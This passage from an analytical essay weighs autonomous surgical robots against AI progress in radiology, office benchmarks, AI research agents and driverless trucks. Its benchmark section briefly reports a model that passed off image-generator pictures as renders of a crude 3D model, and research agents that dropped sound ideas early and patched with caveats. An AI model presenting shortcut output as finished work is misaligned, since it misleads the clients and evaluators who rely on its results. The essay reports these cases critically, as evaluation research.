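Six years later the group moved the robot inside the abdomen. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) used two robot arms, one with a suturing tool and one with the cameras. Threads through the abdominal wall held up the bowel, which moved with each breath.

The new STAR first uses a neural network to analyse the last two seconds of marker movement and detect the pause between breaths, when the tissue is still. The software then generates two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. It discards any plan in which the tool would hit the tissue. The operator picks a plan, and the robot puts in a stitch, waits for a human assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulls the stitch tight. Then it takes a new image.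 If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, it prompts the operator to approve a new plan. If a stitch misses, the operator shifts the tool slightly and the robot tries again.

Saeidi and colleagues first tested this on phantoms, which are artificial pieces of bowel, and had four surgeons do the same job. The surgeons sewed once with hand-held instruments and once with a da Vinci, the most familiar surgical robot, which a surgeon controls entirely from a console.

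| | STAR | Surgeons, hand-held instruments | Surgeons, da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra needle attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Average gap between stitches | 3.05 mm | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.80 mm | 1.04 mm | 0.65 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

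STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. The claim that it sewed more consistently than surgeons rests on the fifth row, which divides the variation in the gaps between stitches by the average gap. In millimetres (fourth row), the surgeons using the da Vinci varied less than STAR did. Saeidi and colleagues divide by the average because small gaps naturally vary less than large ones, and this is a fair way to measure how well someone follows a plan. But fluid escapes through wide gaps, and STAR's were nearly twice as wide as those of the da Vinci surgeons, who had been told to sew as they would in a patient. In STAR's favour, when the team pumped fluid through sample joins in a scanner, it flowed most smoothly through STAR's.

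The team then operated on four living pigs with STAR, and a surgeon operated on a fifth by hand. For safety, they gave the operator more to do, including approving each firing of the needle. STAR placed 66% of its 86 stitches correctly on the first try, and the surgeon placed 57% of 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. STAR took 62 minutes on average and the surgeon took 26. At the invented theatre price of $30 a minute from the earlier cost example, the extra 36 minutes would add almost $1,100 to each operation, and a person would still be supervising.

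All five pigs lived through the planned week, and the joins had healed about equally well. When the researchers then tested the joins under pressure, the surgeon's and two of STAR's held at 1.2 pounds per square inch, the highest pressure tried. STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues write that the robot "could match the performance of expert surgeons" on measures that include leak-free joins. The data don't support that claim, because half of the robot's joins failed at a fifth of the top pressure or less and there was only one surgeon's join to compare them with.

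Saeidi and colleagues present the rise from 57.8% to 83% as a measure of progress since 2016. But the 83% comes from phantoms, and the figure for living pigs is 66%. The robot was also doing a harder job in the later tests, so neither comparison gives a reliable rate of improvement.

### A robot that learns from recordings

Axel Krieger, an engineer who worked on both versions of STAR, has compared it to a car on a carefully mapped route. He told The Robot Report, a trade news site, that his group's next robot "is like teaching a robot to navigate any road, in any condition". That overstates what that robot can do, but its design is completely different from STAR's.

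STAR's engineers wrote most of its procedure by hand. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H* (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), instead trained a robot to imitate recordings of people steering a da Vinci. A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. The hierarchy consists of two policies. In robotics, a policy turns the robot's current view into its next action.

Every three seconds, the high-level policy processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera on a tube that shows the operating area. It outputs the next step in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also outputs a yes-or-no flag for whether something needs correcting and a worded correction, such as "move right arm to the right". The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is yes, and the step otherwise. It combines that phrase with images from the endoscope and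 from cameras on the robot's wrists to produce roughly the next two seconds of movement. Because the instructions are ordinary phrases, a person can also overrule the high-level policy by speaking.

The team recorded about 17 hours of work on 34 gallbladders taken from pigs. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports about 16,000 short labelled sequences, while the researchers' project page, *SRT-H* (2025), reports about 18,000 demonstrations. In some of these, the operator began by deliberately missing a grasp or misaligning the grippers, then showed how to recover.

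Those staged mistakes are probably the most important idea in the design. A robot that has only copied flawless work has no example to follow once it is slightly off course, and in a long procedure it will be off course sooner or later. The part of the operation that SRT-H learned has 17 steps. If a robot did each step correctly 99% of the time and could never recover from an error, its chance of finishing would be

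$$0.99^{17} \approx 0.84$$

To finish 99% of the time, the machine would need to succeed at each step about 99.94% of the time. Learning to recover from a failed step is easier than learning to be that reliable.

Kim and colleagues then gave SRT-H eight gallbladders it had not encountered, and it completed all 17 steps on each without anyone steering it. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the high-level policy chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. The wrong corrections evidently did no lasting damage, perhaps because a new instruction followed three seconds later. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also coped when the researchers changed its starting position or added a blood-like dye.

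The 17 steps cover clipping the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, and cutting each one between the clips. SRT-H did not do the rest of the operation. Before the clipping, a surgeon has to get the instruments into the abdomen, lift the liver out of the way, and free the duct and artery from the fat around them. Afterwards, the surgeon has to detach the gallbladder from the liver and take it out of the patient. Clipping the main bile duct by accident is one of the worst mistakes in gallbladder surgery, and avoiding it depends largely on careful dissection before the first clip.

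People loaded the clips and changed the tools, which a nurse would normally do. If "unaided" in the survey allows for nurses, this help doesn't count against the robot. SRT-H was therefore unaided in a way that STAR never was, but it operated on an organ with no blood pressure or breathing motion. Eight successes also don't rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time.

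The researchers compared the robot with only one expert surgeon. The robot moved its instruments less than the surgeon did, and more smoothly, but was nearly 41% slower. For this test, the researchers altered the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the surgeon and the robot could use the same organ.

### Humanoid robots and their headlines

In July 2026, a team at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that it had used humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two living pigs. ABC News covered the work in *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported in a headline that humanoid robots had operated on "un pacient viu" (a living patient). Someone who read only these headlines would reasonably conclude that a robot had removed a gallbladder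 by itself, and that Mediafax's patient was a person.

The living patient was a pig, as Mediafax explains, and the robots made no decisions. The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time* has an equally dramatic title, but its first lines make clear that "a human drove every move". UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* and the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) both include the word "teleoperated", which the other titles omit. It means that a surgeon at a console steered the robot. These operations were less autonomous than what STAR did in 2016.

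The operations were also new in using Unitree G1s, a commercial robot about five feet tall and 60 pounds, which held ordinary keyhole instruments through adapters. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Surgical First*, a robot worked with a human assistant in one operation, and in the other, two robots worked side by side for a short time. In bench tests the system did better than surgeons with hand-held instruments and worse than a da Vinci. It followed a straight line to within 1.3 mm on average, but strayed 10.4 mm from a circle. Overheating, weak arms and repeated recalibration interrupted the operations.

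Cheap hardware could help meet the survey's requirement that the machine cost less than a surgeon, but someone would still have to write the software that replaces the surgeon.

SRT-H received similar press coverage a year earlier. ZME Science's headline was *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, but the article describes one phase of an operation. Many people who answer questions about robot surgeons probably know the subject mainly from headlines like this.

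### Assistants and blood vessels

Some recent research is about the assistant's job instead of the surgeon's. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tests whether a robot can follow the surgeon's suture and manage the thread, which is close to what a person had to do for STAR. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, one surgeon works on phantoms with a robot assistant and then with human assistants at three levels of experience. In the gallbladder version, the assistant lifts the liver while the surgeon dissects. Robots like these still need a surgeon, but they could be useful in hospitals long before any robot could replace one.

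Surgery inside blood vessels may be the closest to automation. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a review by surgeons and engineers, describes it as "already on the cusp of being automated". A computer can map the vessels from a scan, and the vessels keep the instrument on its route. The work requires few movements, mostly pushing, pulling and twisting a wire, and doctors guide them by X-ray images instead of touch. But most of the robots sold for this work so far are remote-controlled versions of ordinary catheters, and they add expense and time without clear benefits for patients.

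Yang and colleagues see little need to automate a whole procedure. To remove a clot from the brain after a stroke, someone has to enter an artery, steer a wire up to the brain, and pull out the clot. Steering is the hardest part, so they would automate it first and leave the entry to local staff, who can learn it with modest training. This makes sense for patients, because small hospitals could then treat strokes without a specialist on site. But engineers who build exactly what medicine needs may never assemble a machine that works unaided, so the survey's milestone could become feasible without anyone having built a system that meets it.

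Most evidence for autonomous surgery still comes from studies done before trials in patients, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review of remote surgery. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* still gives STAR, a robot that operated on four pigs, as the most advanced example.

### Machines that already operate on patients

Some clinical machines have had considerable independence for years. The ARTAS robot harvests hair follicles for transplants, and TSolution One mills bone for joint replacements. CyberKnife aims beams of radiation at tumours in the brain and spine. In laser eye surgery, the machine reshapes the cornea in a pre-planned pattern. The AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, and *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes it as the first robot with FDA clearance to remove tissue autonomously.

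*Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* goes further and cites the AquaBeam's procedure as evidence that robots can complete an operation autonomously, given human input and planning. By that description, machines have already reached part of the milestone. Yet few people would say that machines have matched surgeons, and I. J. Good's mistake about chess suggests why their caution is justified. The methods engineers found for these jobs don't carry over to the rest of surgery.

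Each machine works where the body hardly changes during treatment, or changes in a way that is easy to track. Bone keeps its shape, and the skull holds a brain tumour in place. CyberKnife doesn't touch the tissue. A doctor decides whether to treat and settles the plan before the machine starts. If something unexpected happens, the machine stops and the doctor takes over, so most of the judgment is still human. People may also be raising the standard, because they tend to stop thinking of a job as skilled once a machine does it. But the survey question is about the whole occupation, and each of these machines does only one procedure.

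Few FDA-cleared surgical robots are this independent. Most of the 49 that Lee and colleagues counted move only under a surgeon's continuous control, and none does a complete procedure with minimal human intervention. A robot that changes its plan partway through surgery is harder for regulators to assess than one that follows a plan approved by a doctor in advance, which they can examine beforehand. The thoracic review predicts that robots that change their plans will need new rules for decisions shared by people and machines. Smaller details can also hinder approval. Saeidi and colleagues thought STAR's fluorescent markers, which stay in the body, would be difficult to get approved, so they began training a network to find the corners of the bowel without them.

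### What holds progress back?

STAR placed 83% of stitches correctly on the first try in phantoms but 66% in living pigs. The difference is a rough measure of how much harder suturing is in a living body. Saeidi and colleagues list the causes. The pigs differed in size, which changed where the instruments could reach. Swollen tissue didn't fit into the jaws of the suturing tool. Gas leaked from the inflated abdomen, and the tool bent against the port it passed through. None of these is an emergency, and a surgeon would handle most of them without much thought.

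Soft tissue is difficult for robots to handle mainly because it changes shape. A robot folding a shirt can see the whole shirt, which is attached to nothing, but an organ is attached to its neighbours, often out of sight. Pulling and cutting also change these attachments, as *Intuition-guided Reinforcement Learning for Soft Tissue Manipulation with Unknown Constraints* points out, so each action alters what the robot has to predict. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* notes that different organs can also look alike to a camera and that the bowel moves by itself. The paper compares anatomy to the road in autonomous driving and predicts that anatomy will delay fully autonomous surgery for a long time.

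Bleeding hides the tissue just when the robot most needs to see it. The dye in the SRT-H experiment tested whether the robot could cope with a change of colour, but not whether it could find a bleeding vessel under a rising pool of blood and close it in time.

Learning from recordings works only for situations that someone has recorded. Kim and colleagues could stage a missed grasp as often as they liked, but not a torn artery, because the organs they used had no circulation. Nobody would deliberately tear an artery in a patient to collect data. Surgeons who meet something for the first time can still draw on their general knowledge of the body.

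Even ordinary data are scarce. SRT-H learned one part of one operation from seventeen hours of recordings, and at that rate, learning everything a surgeon can do would take an enormous amount of recording. Hospitals have far more than seventeen hours of video, and *SurgVIL* (2026) tries to train surgical robots on open-source surgical videos. *Surgical WAM* (2026) aims to learn more from less data by using a model that links actions to their effects. If either approach works well, the supply of examples could grow very quickly, and this seems the most likely way to get a sudden improvement. But an ordinary video doesn't record how hard the surgeon pulled. Surgeons who operate by hand can feel when tissue is about to tear, while SRT-H learned only from images, words and the positions of the robot's arms. Perhaps force matters less than it seems, since surgeons who use robots learn to judge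 tension largely by eye, but nobody has shown that a robot can do the same across many kinds of tissue.

Other robots make up for scarce data with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. Game-playing programs can lose millions of times without doing harm, but each failure in surgery uses up an organ or harms an animal. Even a success uses up the organ, because the same duct can't be cut twice. Saeidi and colleagues used only one comparison animal, partly for ethical reasons. Practising in simulation avoids these losses, but simulated tissue doesn't behave quite like real tissue. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes a cutting program that was accurate in its simulator but sometimes got tangled or pulled the material out of shape on a real robot.

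### Measured against the survey's definition

The survey asks for an unaided machine that does the surgeon's job better and more cheaply. The table sets each system against those conditions.

| System | Worked on | Unaided? | Better than surgeons? | Cheaper? | Part of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2016 | Removed pig tissue and living pigs | No. An operator watched each step | Better joins overall, by its developers' measures | No evidence | Sewing a bowel join in open surgery |
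| STAR, 2022 | Phantoms and four living pigs | No. An operator chose the plan and, in pigs, corrected a third of the stitches | Fewer needle corrections on phantoms, but no clear advantage in pigs | No evidence, and more than twice as slow in pigs | Sewing a bowel join through a keyhole |
| SRT-H, 2025 | Eight removed pig gallbladders | Yes, if people may load clips and change tools | Smoother but slower, with no patient outcomes to compare | No evidence | Clipping and cutting two tubes |
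| UC San Diego humanoids, 2026 | Two living pigs | No. Surgeons made every movement | No. Behind the da Vinci in bench tests | Cheaper hardware, but still needs a surgeon | Removing a gallbladder, under a surgeon's control |
| Clinical devices such as ARTAS, AquaBeam and eye lasers | Patients | Only while carrying out a plan that a doctor has approved | Depends on the procedure | Depends on the procedure, and a doctor is still needed | One procedure each |

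## What do other professions show about the difference between passing a test and doing the job?

Surgical robots are not yet good enough to show how surgeons' work would change if machines did well on surgical tests. But AI already does well on tests of radiology, office work and some kinds of AI research, and driverless trucks carry freight on public roads. These fields give some idea of what a good test result in surgery would mean.

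### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. His forecast about the software could be right even if his advice about jobs was bad.

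The forecast was plausible because reading scans suits a neural network. The input is an image, the question hardly changes from one patient to the next, and hospitals have huge numbers of old scans with known outcomes. Researchers can therefore run a reader study, which compares the answers that software and radiologists give on the same scans. Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms (breast X-rays), does well on this sort of measure. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it correctly classifies most of the cancers that screening finds and about half of interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Radiologists had not caught the interval cancers at screening, so the program seems clearly better than a radiologist.

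The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI-supported screening in practice. It randomly assigned women in Sweden's screening programme either to AI-supported screening or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with advice from the software.

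*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an early analysis of 80,033 women in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports later results in which AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, without a significant rise in false alarms. In the latest analysis, sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening catches) was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI. The AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, but that difference could be due to chance.

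These are good results, but 12% is much less than half. Part of the gap may come from the radiologists. A test on old mammograms counts a cancer as found if the software marks it, but in a clinic a radiologist has to agree that the mark justifies calling the woman back. The software also marks harmless spots, and a radiologist who has dismissed hundreds of those may dismiss a real cancer too. Some interval cancers probably grow so fast that there was little to see at the screening.

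MASAI also doesn't show that software can read mammograms alone, because at least one radiologist read every image. That limits how much work the method can save. If a share *d* of women have two readings and the rest have one, the saving compared with two readings for everyone is

$$\frac{2-(1+d)}{2} = \frac{1-d}{2}$$

which can't exceed 50%. A saving of 44% implies that about 12% of mammograms still had two readers, ignoring the meetings in which radiologists settle disagreements. Saving more would mean letting the software clear some women without any radiologist looking, which the trial didn't test.

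Ten years after Hinton's remark, breast screening is short of radiologists. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that the shortage makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, projects a growing workload because guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies. If reading mammograms becomes cheaper, programmes may screen more people. Radiologists also do much besides reading mammograms, including taking biopsies and advising surgeons on what a scan can and can't rule out. The software has improved since 2016, but hospitals would now have fewer radiologists to use it if they had followed Hinton's advice.

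### Office and freelance work

Two tests published in October 2025 gave very different impressions of how well AI does professional work on a computer. The best model on one test matched or beat professionals almost half the time, while the best model on the other succeeded in one project out of forty.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built at OpenAI that covers 44 occupations done mostly on computers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience each turned a piece of real work into a task with a request, any files needed, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, from Anthropic, did best, and the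 experts judged 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. By December 2025, Arora could cite a win rate of 70.9% in *GDPVAL* (2025). In June 2026, Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first on GDPval with a score of 1890, but this score rates models against one another, so it doesn't show how much their lead over professionals has grown.

The low score came from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects. Most came from freelancers who sold the researchers their past work, along with the brief and the files they had worked from. One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Three evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided by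 majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of the total $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average.

In summer 2026 the score rose sharply. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The models had improved, but each also now had a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised its work and sent it back for revision.

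A third, much broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), used 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. The researchers wrote up to two realistic examples of each task, had 41 language models answer them, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across all the models, 60% of answers were rated 7 or higher, 50% were rated at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were rated better.

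| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | O*NET task study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tested | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Whole freelance projects | Written tasks from most occupations |
| Usual time for a person | 2.3 hours (median) | 11.5 hours (median) | Mostly 1 to 10 hours |
| What the judges decided | Whether the AI's or the professional's work was better | Whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's | Whether a manager would use the answer without edits |
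| Earliest result for the best models | 47.6% | 2.5% | About 60% in mid-2024, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Newest result for the best models | 70.9% | 15.8% | Above 70% in late 2025, on 1.5-hour tasks |

(The 2.3 hours is from *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's energy use. GDPval's tasks average 7 hours because a few take weeks.)

The greater length of freelance projects seems to explain little of the difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in a task's length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points.

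The kind of work matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents, tables and slides, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index includes architecture, animation, product design and games, where an agent has to operate graphics programs and check whether the result looks right. Even in 2025, agents often succeeded at freelance projects that resembled office work, such as writing a report or coding an interactive chart.

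A whole project also has more ways to fail. In the first round, evaluators found that 36% of the AI's submissions were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One kind of failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, which no client would pay for, however good the footage.

The two tests also set slightly different standards. Both count a tie with the professional as a success, but in GDPval the model can win when the human's work is also poor, while evaluators for the index judge whether the client would accept the result. The judgments in GDPval are also quite uncertain, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Evaluators for the index agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would nearly always say no. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that evaluators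 would agree on close cases, which will become more common as the models improve.

### What the office tests leave out

All three studies give the AI everything it needs at the start. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on private information, proprietary software, unwritten knowledge or talking to people, and found that models performed worse when given less background on a task. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve teamwork or discussion with the client, and Mertens and colleagues had to fit each task into a single written prompt, whereas real clients often don't know what they want until they see a first draft. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

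AI can score well on an occupation's tasks without being close to doing the job. In the O*NET study, AI did best in installation, maintenance and repair, where 69.0% of its answers were acceptable, and worst in law, where 49.8% were. Yet mechanics are not closer to replacement than lawyers. Mertens and colleagues tested only work with a substantial written part, so a mechanic's score covers things like service reports and leaves out the repair itself. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that today's robots can do little of a general repairer's work even in highly controlled conditions. For healthcare practitioners, a group that includes surgeons, 64.9% of answers were acceptable, but that score also covers written work, such as clinic letters, and leaves out operating on patients.

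Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, came closer to a real job by testing models on the regular work of their own research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the background information themselves. In an earlier attempt, AI failed every task a senior researcher gave it, and he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have now scored 65% on average. That is fast progress, but the score measures the share of requirements they met, so it doesn't show how much of their work was ready to use.

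Somebody also has to find out which work is ready to use. Suppose a task takes an expert *h* hours, checking the AI's version takes *c* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *s*. If the expert redoes every failure, the average time with AI is

$$c + (1-s)h$$

so AI saves time only if *c* is less than *sh*. For a GDPval task of median length and a success rate of 47.6%, checking has to take less than 67 minutes. At 70.9%, it can take up to 100 minutes. GDPval's graders needed over an hour on average to compare two or more pieces of work. Checking a single piece should be quicker, and Patwardhan and colleagues did find that trying the model first could save experts time and money. But the saving is much smaller than the model's own speed suggests, and an expert who checks carelessly to save more time will let some failures through.

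AI is not yet a reliable checker for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older AI models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. One project required a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and made the pictures with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, a skill the agents also lack.

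Tests like these measure what AI could do, not how much work it has taken over. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic effect seems to be growing more slowly than the number of benchmarks it has beaten. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will produce acceptable answers to between 88% and 97% of the tasks in their study, but they call this a fast scenario because it assumes that recent progress continues. They expect many jobs to be rearranged, with people keeping the parts that AI does badly.

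### AI researchers

In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave their own job the latest date of the four occupations. The companies that employ many of them now argue that AI is starting to do that job. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two such claims. In June 2026, Anthropic pointed to Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, as judged by a language model. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, although the 81-page document that accompanied the release doesn't mention this. Outside researchers can't easily check either claim.

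Good public evidence shows that AI does well on research tasks that come with a score to improve. For example, agents have beaten human experts at making small language models train faster. An agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that raise the score. But researchers also have to choose the question, decide what evidence would settle it, and recognise when an approach has failed.

Kirgis and colleagues tested these abilities with a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the main question from each of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't have seen the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and powerful computers for experiments. Researchers who wrote the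 original papers then reviewed the results as they would for NeurIPS, where they had submitted their own. Before the test, the median estimate among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one software bug, which the researchers had to do for them. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors. But both papers got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

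The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after getting weak results on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another tried a few methods that didn't work and concluded that no method could, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their money unspent.

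The experiment has obvious weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the organisers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The organisers also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. Still, the AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, so simple prejudice is unlikely to explain their criticism. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly, except that the model spent all its money in just over two days.

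The companies' claims and these rejections can both be right. If most progress in AI comes from improving known measures, agents could speed it up greatly without being able to write a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies consists of such improvements. The survey's milestone, though, requires a machine to do the researcher's job without help, including giving up on a bad idea.

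### Truck drivers

Respondents in 2016 expected truck driving to be the first of the four jobs that machines could do, and gave it even odds of happening by 2027. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, describes the autonomous trucking industry in the early 2020s as "a graveyard of failed startups", although he writes that the task looks easy to automate because it is mostly highway driving on a known route.

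Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight without drivers in spring 2025, with daytime trips between Dallas and Houston, and later added night driving and longer routes. *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* (Jacobs) describes a run from Fort Worth to Phoenix that takes the truck about 15 hours. By law, a human driver must rest for 10 hours after 11 hours of driving, so the trip would take one driver about twice as long. By the end of June 2026, Aurora had ten routes and had completed almost 440,000 driverless miles, according to *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026).

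All ten routes are in the Sun Belt, the southern United States, where drivers seldom meet snow or ice. The trucks can handle the range of climates there, but their record provides almost no evidence of how they would drive in a Minnesota winter. They also keep to highway freight. When the haulage company Value Truck signed up, Aurora said Value Truck's own drivers would concentrate on local deliveries. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that the founder of Kodiak, a competitor, is also prioritizing highways. A truck driver's job also includes driving on city streets and in crowded loading yards, which is harder.

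Removing people from the cab has also taken time. After Aurora's first driverless trips, the truck maker Paccar asked it to put an observer in the driver's seat. Aurora said the observer didn't drive and that the request had nothing to do with safety. Early in 2026, only 10 of Aurora's 30 trucks ran fully driverless. Its new trucks, from another manufacturer, have nobody in the front, though someone from roadside assistance may ride in the back. That person doesn't supervise the driving but may help after a breakdown, which a human driver would otherwise have to handle.

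Aurora claimed a perfect safety record when its trucks had covered about 250,000 driverless miles. If the trucks had a serious crash every 83,000 miles on average, they would have about a 5% chance of covering 250,000 miles without one. A long-haul driver can cover more than 83,000 miles in a year, and one who had a serious crash every year would soon lose their job. The trucks are probably far safer than that, but 250,000 miles is too few to show that they are as safe as a good driver.

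The survey also requires the machine to be cheaper. Aurora lost $816 million in 2025 on revenue of $3 million, but most of that money presumably went to development, so the loss doesn't show what a trip costs. The company expects its new hardware to cost at most half as much as the old, and one carrier has agreed to buy 500 trucks. Robots in general are still expensive. Anthropic estimates that they can do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but compete with human workers on cost in only 0.3% of all job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

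Some of the remaining obstacles aren't technical. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the state issued its first permits to test driverless trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules. The survey told respondents to ignore such delays, but anyone who does so still has to decide whether driving on ten highways in warm places counts as doing a truck driver's job.

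### Work that nobody can check first

Aurora's trucks differ from the other machines here because nobody checks their decisions, such as when to change lanes, before they take effect. A radiologist looks at every mammogram in MASAI, and a client can refuse a bad animation. Without such a check, Aurora has to show in advance that the whole system is safe enough for each kind of route. It does this with a safety case, a body of evidence that an outside company has reviewed. Aurora also takes on the responsibility that a professional normally carries, because there is no driver to blame.

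An autonomous surgical robot would be in the same position but with less room for error, because it can't pull over as a truck can, and a bad cut harms the patient at once. A surgeon can sometimes repair the damage, but can't put the patient back as they were and let the robot try again.

Office work allows exactly that. Suppose an AI writes an acceptable report 70% of the time. If its failures are independent and someone can recognise a good report, the chance of getting at least one in four attempts is

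$$1 - 0.3^4 \approx 99\%$$

Patwardhan and colleagues used this method when they had GPT-5 produce four versions and a judge choose the best. A surgical robot could do something similar while planning, by comparing thousands of routes to a tumour on a scan. Once it starts cutting, it has only one attempt, so it can't raise a 70% success rate by trying several times and keeping the best result. The same test score would therefore mean much less in surgery than in an office, and engineers can't improve it with the simple methods that improved the office scores.

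The research agents' failures would also be more worrying in an operating theatre. Surgeons sometimes have to abandon a keyhole operation and open the abdomen because the anatomy is unclear or the bleeding won't stop, and they have to decide early enough for it to help. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment received clear warnings but kept going with small corrections. A surgical robot would run on different software, so nobody knows whether it would do the same, and we couldn't find out by testing how neatly it sews.

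Robots will probably get the easiest patients first, just as driverless trucks got the easiest routes. Surgeons would then do fewer routine operations, and a larger share of their patients would be difficult cases, much as Value Truck's drivers will do more of their driving on local streets. Trainee surgeons learn largely on routine operations, so a hospital that gave all of those operations to robots might eventually find it harder to train surgeons for the difficult ones.

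## How is it decided that a milestone has been reached, and how good were the forecasts?

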